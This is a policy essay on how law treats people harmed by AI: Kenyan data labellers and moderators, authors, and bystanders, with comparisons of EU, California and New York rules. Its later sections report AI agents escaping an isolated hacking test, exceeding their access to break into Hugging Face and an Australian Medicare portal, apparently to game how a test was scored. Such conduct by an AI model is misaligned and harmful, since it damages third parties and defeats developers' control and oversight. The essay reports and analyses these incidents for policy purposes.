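Press reports describe these clauses in opposite ways. Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* describes the bill as granting immunity to companies such as Meta and Google. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a response to concern about working conditions.

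The text is closer to TechCabal's description, because none of the three clauses expressly stops a worker from suing the client. But the workers have reason to worry, since clause 11 makes the outsourcing firm "responsible for any claim", and Meta's lawyers could argue that parliament meant only the firm to be responsible. However, the clause is limited to claims "in relation to the contract of service". A claim for human trafficking or negligence does not obviously depend on that contract, and might survive.

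The difference matters most when the outsourcing firm cannot pay. In a hypothetical case, a labeller named Njeri develops PTSD while labelling videos for an American AI company, and a court awards her $20,000 against the Nairobi firm that hired her. Meanwhile, the AI company has ended the contract that provided most of the firm's income, and the firm is insolvent. Clause 11 helps Njeri win her case because the firm cannot blame its client, but it does not help her collect the money unless she can also sue the client.

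In July 2026 the press reported a proposal to recognise remote workers as employees, which appears to be Cheruiyot's bill rather than a new one. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, told members that "Clause 10" would cover people working remotely in outsourcing, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Clause 10 of Cheruiyot's bill does this. If it is the same bill, it would both recognise remote workers as employees and make the outsourcing firm responsible for their claims.

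Recognition as an employee would help a labeller who works from home, since Kenyan employees have rights to notice, paid leave and severance pay. But the drafting might make a labeller with a freelance agreement an employee without an employer, because an employer must have signed a "contract of service" and the company running the labelling website would say that it has signed none.

Cheruiyot has openly described the changes as "laws which the industry is asking us to review" to attract investment, and said that Kenyan labour law would still apply, Kenyans.co.ke reports. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court. They claim it resulted from intense lobbying by big tech companies and their local agents after the lawsuits against Meta, as Nderi reports in *Kenya* (2025). The Senate asked the court to dismiss the petition as speculative.

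The sponsor himself says that industry asked for the changes, which is unusually direct evidence for Stigler's view of regulation. It is less clear which part of the industry gains. A commercial lawyer quoted by Tech in Africa warned that clause 11 might deter large outsourcing firms, which would bear more risk. But their foreign clients would find it easier to argue that workers should sue somebody else. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the Kenya Union of Gig Workers wants three clauses amended because it thinks they favour foreign investors over local workers.

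The Senate gave the bill its third reading on 7 August 2025, and Mzalendo's record shows no presidential assent. A different bill with the same name became law in December 2024, which has probably added to the confusion.

### Rules from outside Kenya

The EU AI Act regulates data labelling without protecting labellers. Article 10 lists annotation and labelling among the steps that providers of high-risk systems must manage properly, because bad labels can make a system inaccurate or biased. A developer could use labels from people who earned $1.32 an hour and developed PTSD and still comply, as long as the labels were good.

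The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer to what a freelance labeller needs. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. They must presume that a person is an employee if a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. They must also prevent platforms from dismissing people by algorithm alone. The directive applies wherever the platform is based, but only to work done inside the EU. It could not have protected Asia, who took orders from an algorithm in Nairobi, though it could protect a labeller who does the same in Lisbon.

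A third EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, was designed for supply chains that cross borders. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and to prevent or end them. Meta's European sales are large enough for the directive to apply to it, and a firm like Sama would probably count as one of its suppliers. The original directive also required every member state to let victims claim compensation from a company that had negligently failed in these duties.

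EU lawmakers narrowed the directive in early 2026, as part of the same drive for competitiveness that delayed the AI Act. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For foreign companies, only turnover within the EU counts. The largest AI companies may still be covered, so data workers lose more from the removal of the EU-wide right to compensation than from the higher threshold. Victims now depend on each country's ordinary law, and companies need not comply with the directive until July 2029.

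The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has been preparing the first global standard on platform work. In June 2025 its members chose to make it a binding convention with a recommendation attached, and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. An ILO convention normally takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, and it binds only the countries that ratify. A convention adopted in June 2026 therefore could not protect anyone in Kenya by the end of that year. It would also be better suited to labellers who work through platforms than to those employed in an outsourcing firm's office.

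| Rule | Covers data work done in Nairobi? | Can workers there use it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Only the quality of the labels | No |
| **Platform Work Directive** | No | No |
| **Due diligence directive** | Probably, if the client is large enough | No, as duties start in 2029 and the EU-wide right to compensation has gone |
| **ILO platform-work convention** | Only if Kenya ratifies it | No |

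The narrowing of the due diligence directive is good evidence for the claim that lawmakers neglect data workers, because the directive was the only one of these rules that could have made Meta responsible for workers in Nairobi. But data workers lost that remedy in a dispute that was mostly about factories, farms and paperwork.

### Moore's argument about data protection

Data protection law may not help data workers, even though they produce data. The political economist Phoebe Moore doubts that it protects working people in general. In *Problems in protections for working data subjects* (2023), she argues that EU rules are more likely to protect consumers, because the rules treat every "data subject" as the same kind of person.

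Moore's argument starts with consent, one of the legal grounds on which the GDPR lets an organisation use personal data. An employee who refuses to let the company track their keystrokes may lose their income, so their agreement means much less than that of a shopping app user, who can switch apps if they dislike the terms. The law nevertheless gives both people much the same individual rights. Moore thinks it describes people as if they were "suspended in mid-air", apart from their managers, colleagues and need for wages. None of the workers she interviewed for an earlier report to the European Parliament had learned what data their employer would collect, or why, though she acknowledges that the sample was small.

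She concludes that other laws have to fill the gap, and points to Germany, where employees' representatives have a say in how a company introduces such technology. She gives consent more weight than it has in practice, where, as she notes, employers can rely on other legal grounds. She was also writing about the 2022 draft of the AI Act, not the final version, which includes a duty to inform staff that has been postponed.

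Moore writes about people whose employers collect data on them, such as warehouse staff, rather than people who label data for a living. Her argument applies to labellers when software measures their speed and accuracy. The GDPR may protect such workers even in Nairobi, since it covers data that a company's EU branch handles, wherever the person lives. Meta's Irish subsidiary is a defendant in the Kenyan case, so a moderator might have a right to see performance records held in Dublin. But Kenyan data workers complain mainly of low pay, dismissal and what they had to watch, and a copy of their records would not remedy any of these.

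### Jobs, wages and the case for labour law

Sama called Motaung's allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta usually answers that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, MyJoyOnline reports. The industry's more persuasive defence is that these are formal jobs in a city where many young people cannot find one.

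Some evidence for this comes from a randomised trial. The economists David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kelly Wahnschafft found that applicants whom Sama trained and then referred for a job went on to earn more, on average, than applicants who got neither. The trial measured only employment and earnings, so it cannot show whether the extra money made up for doing work like Wabe's.

Kenya's government has a related fear that lawsuits will drive clients away. In April 2026 Sama announced it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama had tried to keep the work and issued the layoff notices under Kenya's Employment Act. That Act entitles redundant workers to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Sama, not Meta, would owe roughly $400 to someone who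 had worked for two years at the moderators' old wage of $414 a month.

Supporters of the bill can cite these cuts as a warning, but the cuts can equally support the case for making clients liable, since more than a thousand people lost their jobs because of one client's decision. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, discusses a separate suit over Facebook posts that preceded the murder of an Ethiopian professor. She thinks the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it is so eager for outsourcing work.

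Another objection is that none of this belongs in AI law. Call centre staff and garment workers also work for contractors of foreign brands and face low pay and sudden dismissal. Labour law already has rules on wages, safety and unions, while the EU AI Act is mainly a product safety law. A data worker with PTSD needs treatment and compensation, and it makes little difference to them whether they watched the videos to train a model or only to moderate a website.

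This view seems largely right about which kind of law fits, and Kenya partly supports it. The rulings most favorable to the moderators rest on ordinary employment and constitutional law. In *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, Omelo and Nyarianya report that in another case a Kenyan court gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that nobody protects data workers because AI laws don't mention them.

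But labour law is national and usually follows the employment contract, whereas this work crosses borders and the client signs a different contract. Motaung still has no final ruling under labour law after more than four years. AI laws could help without replacing labour law. For example, the EU already requires providers of high-risk systems to document their labelling, and it could require them to document the labellers' working conditions too.

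### How data workers organised

Data workers in Kenya have organised more than Olson's theory would suggest. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, with help from Kenya's communications workers' union. One of its founders, Richard Mathenge, had spent two years at Sama as an annotator and team leader. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary with former colleagues, Mathenge calls for living wages, clearer recruitment and a role for unions.

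The Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general is now Asia, speaks for people who prepare training data. Koebler reports that it wants better pay and mental health care, and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. These agreements make organising especially hard, because workers who are not allowed to describe their jobs can hardly compare conditions or give evidence to a journalist. In August 2025 the association's president, Joan Kinyua, opposed the bill at a joint press conference with the moderators, as shown in a photograph in Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*.

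The moderators had worked in one office, so they knew one another and lost their jobs at the same time, which probably made it easier to sue. They also had an experienced lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, and support from the British non-profit Foxglove. Labellers who work at home for different websites have few of these advantages.

### What authors had that data workers lacked

Authors also produce material that AI companies use to train models, and in one case they obtained far more money much sooner. In August 2024, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in California for copying their books without permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion 13 months later, in September 2025. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covers about 482,000 books and provides roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees, which authors often have to share with their publishers.

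The money was compensation for pirated copies, not payment for training a model. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy and scan printed books. But the company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and he ruled that keeping these in a permanent collection was not fair use. If Anthropic had bought every book, authors would probably have received no more than their ordinary royalties.

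The authors had a strong position for three reasons. First, copyright is a property right, so they could sue Anthropic without ever having had a contract with it. Second, American law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, even when the owner cannot prove a loss. Third, the judge had allowed the authors to sue as a class. With 482,000 books at issue, Anthropic faced damages of about $360 million to more than $72 billion if it lost, which gave it a very good reason to settle.

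Data workers have no right in their labels comparable to an author's copyright. The outsourcing contract normally gives the client everything the workers produce, and a tag such as "violent" is too short and unoriginal for copyright. Their claims depend on how someone treated them, so they have to prove much more detail than authors do. This may be one reason owners of intellectual property bring so many of the AI disputes that reach court.

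Groups can also win compensation without a property right. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to content moderators in the United States who had developed, or risked developing, psychological injuries. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre mentions this settlement in its account of the Kenyan case. The comparison is useful because the American moderators had also worked for outsourcing firms.

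| | Authors | American moderators | Kenyan moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company sued** | Anthropic | Facebook | Meta and its contractors |
| **Main legal basis** | Copyright | Unsafe working conditions | Employment and human rights law |
| **First suit** | August 2024 | September 2018 | May 2022 |
| **Outcome** | $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 | $52 million settlement in May 2020 | No final judgment or settlement by December 2026 |
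| **Amount** | About $3,000 per book, before fees | At least $1,000 each, and more with a diagnosis | No final award |

The American moderators did similar work for the same company, through similar contracts, and settled in 20 months. They had no copyright to rely on, but they could sue as a class of more than 11,000 people in the home state of Facebook, now Meta, where the company could not dispute the court's authority over it. Meta spent over two years disputing the Kenyan courts' authority. The Kenyans may also be asking for much more than Meta is willing to pay, which would delay a settlement in any country.

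Citizenship seems to matter less than location. The American settlement depended on where moderators had worked, and the authors' settlement on whether someone had registered the book with the US Copyright Office in time. A Kenyan novelist with a registered book would qualify for the same $3,000 as an American, and an American whose publisher had not registered the book would get nothing. Most of the seven million pirated copies fell outside the authors' settlement, either because they were duplicates or because they did not meet conditions such as timely registration.

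Organisation and visibility do not explain the gap well either. The Kenyan moderators had a union, skilled lawyers and years of international press coverage, arguably more than many of the authors who will receive money ever sought. They lacked a right they could enforce quickly against the company at the top of the chain. The publicity has probably helped keep their case alive, but it also drew the attention of a president who wanted the lawsuits to stop.

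## Bystanders harmed by the most advanced AI systems

A patient whose hospital appointment disappears because an escaped AI agent has disabled the booking system is a bystander, or third party, and may not even know that AI was involved. The Kenyan moderators, by contrast, know which platform's videos they watched, and they had an employer to complain to. Victims of sexual deepfakes are third parties too, but they can at least see the fake picture.

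### Why markets protect bystanders least

Customers who distrust an AI company can cancel their subscriptions, investors can sell their shares, and workers can leave, although they may lose a lot by leaving. Bystanders have no contract with the company and buy nothing from it, so they cannot withdraw in these ways. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and pollution is the usual example.

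In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to test an AI agent that can break into computers. A sealed test environment would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm (the chance of an escape multiplied by the damage it would do). Only $1 million of that harm would fall on the developer and its customers, and the other $9 million would fall on strangers. The sealed environment is worth five times what it costs, but the developer would lose $1 million by paying for it.

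Lawmakers can order the developer to seal the environment, or they can make it compensate bystanders after they are harmed. Compensation depends on somebody suing, and Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, explains why people often don't. They may not notice that an AI system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it, which she calls the knowledge gap. Each person's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. This threshold problem resembles Olson's argument about group size.

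Courts also limit what bystanders can claim. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of households from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not sue for negligence over lost income alone, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent has disabled its payment provider would probably face the same obstacle.

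### Gaps in privacy law and in responsibility for AI agents

Privacy law has a similar gap. *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi that passes a pedestrian. The taxi's sensors identify the pedestrian as a person and track their movements, and the company may later use the recording to train other taxis. Most privacy laws assume a one-to-one relationship between a company and a person who uses its service. The pedestrian has no such relationship, and can avoid the sensors only by staying off the street.

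The GDPR covers the pedestrian only if the recording could identify them. According to Sella-Villa, data that only places someone in a group has usually not met this test, even though companies and the police can use it to make decisions that affect the whole group. He considers the EU AI Act the strongest protection for third parties' privacy, but still inadequate. Removing information about pedestrians could make the taxis less safe, so a company that wants to protect pedestrians' privacy has to weigh it against safety.

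Protecting one group can create problems for another. Sella-Villa points out that testing hiring software for discrimination may require data about people who never applied for the job.

When an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, harms a bystander, it is hard to decide who was at fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from the developer through the deployer and the user to the "recipient", who experiences what the agent does but had no part in producing it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the user who knows the task may not know its weaknesses. An agent also chooses how to reach its goal, so the step that caused the harm may be one that nobody foresaw.

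People's legal liability for accidents their tools cause usually depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. Reed and colleagues warn of an "accountability gap" and suggest that regulators divide responsibility according to what each company knew and could control. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would place more responsibility on developers, so it does not obviously serve the company's interests.

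### What California and New York require

California passed the first American state law aimed at disasters involving the most advanced models. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of the law's duties apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

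The law is mainly concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
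- escaped the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are high. A cyberattack by an agent that cost 60,000 households $15,000 each would cause $900 million in damage, which is below the threshold. Falls in share prices do not count, so the law is unusual in giving investors' losses less weight than other people's.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and every three months they normally send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

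Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and any loss of control that injures even one person. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but they cannot use California's public records law to read companies' reports. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without names. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation.

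An injured bystander therefore gets no money under this law and has no right to be told about the incident. The law does let employees who work on safety incidents sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, and they can recover their legal fees. This may help bystanders indirectly, since insiders are often the first to know about a danger. The law also leaves older kinds of claims in place, so a bystander can still try to sue for negligence.

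New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It will take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. They must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The Act creates no private right of action.

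Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Suppose the invented developer had promised a sealed test environment in its published plan and then decided not to build one. Keeping the promise would cost $2 million. Breaking it would risk $1 million in harm to the developer and its customers, plus a $1 million penalty if the state caught it, so breaking the promise would be cheaper unless the state was certain to catch it. With the original $10 million penalty, the developer would have risked up to $11 million.

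### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has separate duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, keep it secure, assess and reduce risks to the public, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A single death can count as a serious incident, and the Act sets no minimum for financial damage. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days.

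These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act gives companies that build products on these models a specific right to complain about the models' developers. It does not give bystanders that right or any right to compensation.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
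| **Threshold for harm** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage; one injury if the developer loses control | Same | No fixed number; one death can be enough |
| **Who must be told** | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Main enforcer** | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
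| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Compensation for bystanders** | None | None | None |

European bystanders may get more protection from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone or damages their private property, they can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, even if they never used the product. This counts against the claim that lawmakers neglect third parties. However, the directive does not cover purely financial losses, and it would probably not help if a model escaped during internal testing, before it went on the market. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a proposal that would have made it easier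 to prove that an AI company was at fault.

### Whether California's audit law affects injured people

A third American law could have taken away some of bystanders' existing claims. California's Senate Bill 813 concerns private organisations that check whether AI systems are safe. The first version to address AI, from March 2025, gave developers "civil immunity for harms" that a certified system caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). If a certified agent had wiped a dentist's patient records, the dentist could have lost a lawsuit against the developer because of the certificate, however careless the developer had been.

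CalMatters' *SB 813* shows that legislators weakened this protection for companies over successive drafts. In a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and the dentist would have had to prove otherwise. The final law, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, contains neither the earlier protection nor this presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, so the developer can show the court its audit, but the dentist can still argue that the auditor missed the problem.

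The law therefore changes injured people's claims very little. It does not require any company to have an audit, and the state has until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. Its main benefit to bystanders is that legislators removed the immunity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how these laws work when the harm is real but far below $1 billion. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped the isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*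 (2026).

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a test. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The victims were Hugging Face and the owners of five customer datasets that the agents accessed. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a fuller report on 26 August.

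It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. The attack was the kind of unsupervised conduct the law describes, but there were no reported injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a hacking test, and the state could respond that the test was not meant to make them deceive OpenAI or attack a stranger. If OpenAI filed a report, the public has no right to see it.

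The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU AI Act generally excludes research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the incident. Even so, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies' agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

Hugging Face can try to sue under older laws. A federal law against computer crime lets victims claim their losses, but it mainly covers intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an AI agent attacks on its own. Hugging Face at least knows who attacked it and can afford lawyers, but if the five datasets contained information about other people, those people may not know about the attack.

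### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

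Perhaps no patient suffered any harm. But if one had, the government could not have warned them in June, July or August.

None of the three laws was designed for this situation. A report under SB 53 would have gone to an emergency office in California, which may pass reports to the federal government and to other parts of the state government. The law does not mention foreign governments. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to notify people of serious breaches, but an organisation cannot report a breach it doesn't know about.

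| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| **Who was harmed** | Hugging Face and the owners of five datasets | The Australian government, and possibly patients, though the direct effects were minor |
| **When others learned of it** | OpenAI told the public on 21 July | The Australian government learned in September |
| **SB 53** | In force, but it may not cover an attack without injuries or huge losses | Same, and no duty to tell a foreign government |
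| **RAISE Act** | Not in force | Not in force |
| **EU AI Act** | May not apply to tests before release | Unlikely to help, as the victim was outside the EU |

A developer that learns its agent has broken into someone's system should have to tell that person or organisation promptly, but the rules don't require this. Companies may reasonably want to keep some details from the public because other hackers could use them, but that is a poor reason to keep them from the victim.

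### Two lawsuits that try to fill the gap

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Xinhua reports two legal grounds, both much older than SB 53: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights the whole community shares. Other states had already used their general powers. Pennsylvania joined a coalition that demanded information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

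California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. If so, the attack on Hugging Face was unusual mainly because so many people heard about it.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This answers the problem that Reed and colleagues raise, because a company that has lost control of its agents many times has reason to expect it to happen again. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it also suggests that the whole industry knew about the danger. OpenAI adds that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

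The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. The suit also asks for restitution, but restitution generally returns money to the people who paid it, and bystanders did not pay OpenAI.

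Public nuisance claims could lead to larger sums. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to cities and counties in California that had sued them over lead paint. The money was to deal with lead hazards in homes, not to compensate children the paint had already poisoned. Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of products.

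Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Like California, they rely on state law against unfair business practices, and they quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

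Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, a limit that voters placed on private parties in 2004. The state's Supreme Court has since accepted that an organisation may meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to the practice it is challenging, so the case could still proceed. To win, the nonprofits would have to persuade the court that developing a legal product is unfair because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Private parties cannot win damages under this law, so even a complete victory would not compensate anyone.

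### Why the largest group of all got laws

California and New York both passed laws in 2025 to protect the public from AI disasters. Olson's theory does not explain these laws, because it predicts that the public, as the most diffuse group, will get very little. The idea that legislators wait for a disaster does not explain them either, because both laws passed before the attack on Hugging Face.

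Bystanders gained protection partly because other people organised on the public's behalf. The California Legislature's *SB 53* names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the groups behind the bill. A few donors who care enough about a danger can pay for a campaign that protects everyone, which is consistent with Olson's theory. The campaigns also found willing legislators, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, who fit Wilson's description of entrepreneurial politics. These legislators and donors are themselves at risk from the most advanced AI systems, but not from the harms that asylum seekers or labellers in Nairobi face.

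Expert warnings gave the campaigns credibility. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a bill stronger than SB 53 that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. He then brought together experts, and SB 53's opening section cites their report. Expert warnings help explain why California returned to the subject within a year, but not why SB 53 required less, since many experts had also supported SB 1047.

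Companies' willingness to accept light rules explains this better. SB 53 notes that the main developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue. Anthropic publicly endorsed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version as a "light-touch approach". To reduce opposition, legislators then dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis. They also made one part stricter by lowering the threshold for deaths from 100 to 50.

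New York followed a similar course. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept some of the original provisions. Her stated reason was that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. That is a reasonable objection to a law with penalties of $30 million, but it does not explain why the penalties had to fall by 90% once the text was more specific.

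These laws seem to exist mainly because of advocates and experts, and to be weak in large part because of industry resistance. The history of SB 813 supports this. The version that a committee considered on 1 July 2026 would have created a state commission to publish safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it. The law that Newsom signed has no commission, so the publicity around the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had announced seven weeks earlier, was apparently not enough to save it.

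Olson's theory therefore does better than it first appears to. The public got laws, but those laws give injured people no remedy, and California's main attempt at enforcement relies on older law. The narrow definition of catastrophe also leaves out many harms. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that SB 53 ignores disinformation, environmental damage and government systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that even these modest laws could be prime targets of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI rules.

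### The case for reporting rules

The strongest defence of these laws is that compensation does little after a catastrophe. It cannot help people who have died, and the company may be unable to pay. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would need two years of revenue to cover $1 billion in damage, even if it had no other costs. A reporting rule that reveals a dangerous pattern early enough for someone to stop it helps bystanders more than a right to sue a bankrupt company.

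Companies add that nobody yet knows exactly which tests make an advanced model safe. A law that fixed the tests in 2025 might have required the wrong ones, whereas a duty to publish a plan lets companies improve their methods and lets outsiders compare them. The duty also makes it harder for a careless company to gain an advantage by quietly dropping precautions that its competitors pay for. BSA, a trade group for software companies, made a similar argument against SB 813, saying that the state should first find out where independent checks are needed, or it might risk "prematurely privileging" particular methods.

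These were good arguments in 2025, but the incidents of 2026 have weakened them. Regulators know that a hacking test should not be able to reach other people's computers, even if they may not know how to prove that a model is safe. Outsiders can compare companies' plans, but secrecy keeps them from comparing the incident reports that would show whether the plans work.

Anthropic now says that transparency is no longer enough. In 2024 it wanted industry and government to try out independent testing before making it compulsory. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation", in a passage that the Assembly committee quotes. He compared AI models with aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block the release of any model that failed.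 Stigler would point out that a company with Anthropic's resources can afford such tests more easily than a new competitor. The proposal would still protect bystanders better than a published plan does, provided that it also covered models still in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a ban on release would not have stopped them.

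## Which harms get recorded and which reach court

Few of those harmed by AI are as well placed to sue as Hugging Face. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied US federal court opinions, in which judges explain their rulings, to find out who does get to court over AI. In April 2026 they searched the government's online archive for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages. They found 727, the oldest from 2006. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559.

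In 217 of these, AI was only a tool in the litigation, for example when someone used a chatbot to write a court filing. The other 342 were about AI itself.

| Who sued | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, including class actions | 150 | 43.9% |
| Corporations | 138 | 40.4% |
| Investors and shareholders | 23 | 6.7% |
| Government bodies | 21 | 6.1% |
| Others, such as universities and non-profits | 10 | 2.9% |

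Companies sued mostly over intellectual property, such as patents, copyright and trade secrets, which was involved in 59% of the 138 opinions with a corporate plaintiff. Corporations were also the defendants in 265 of the 342 opinions.

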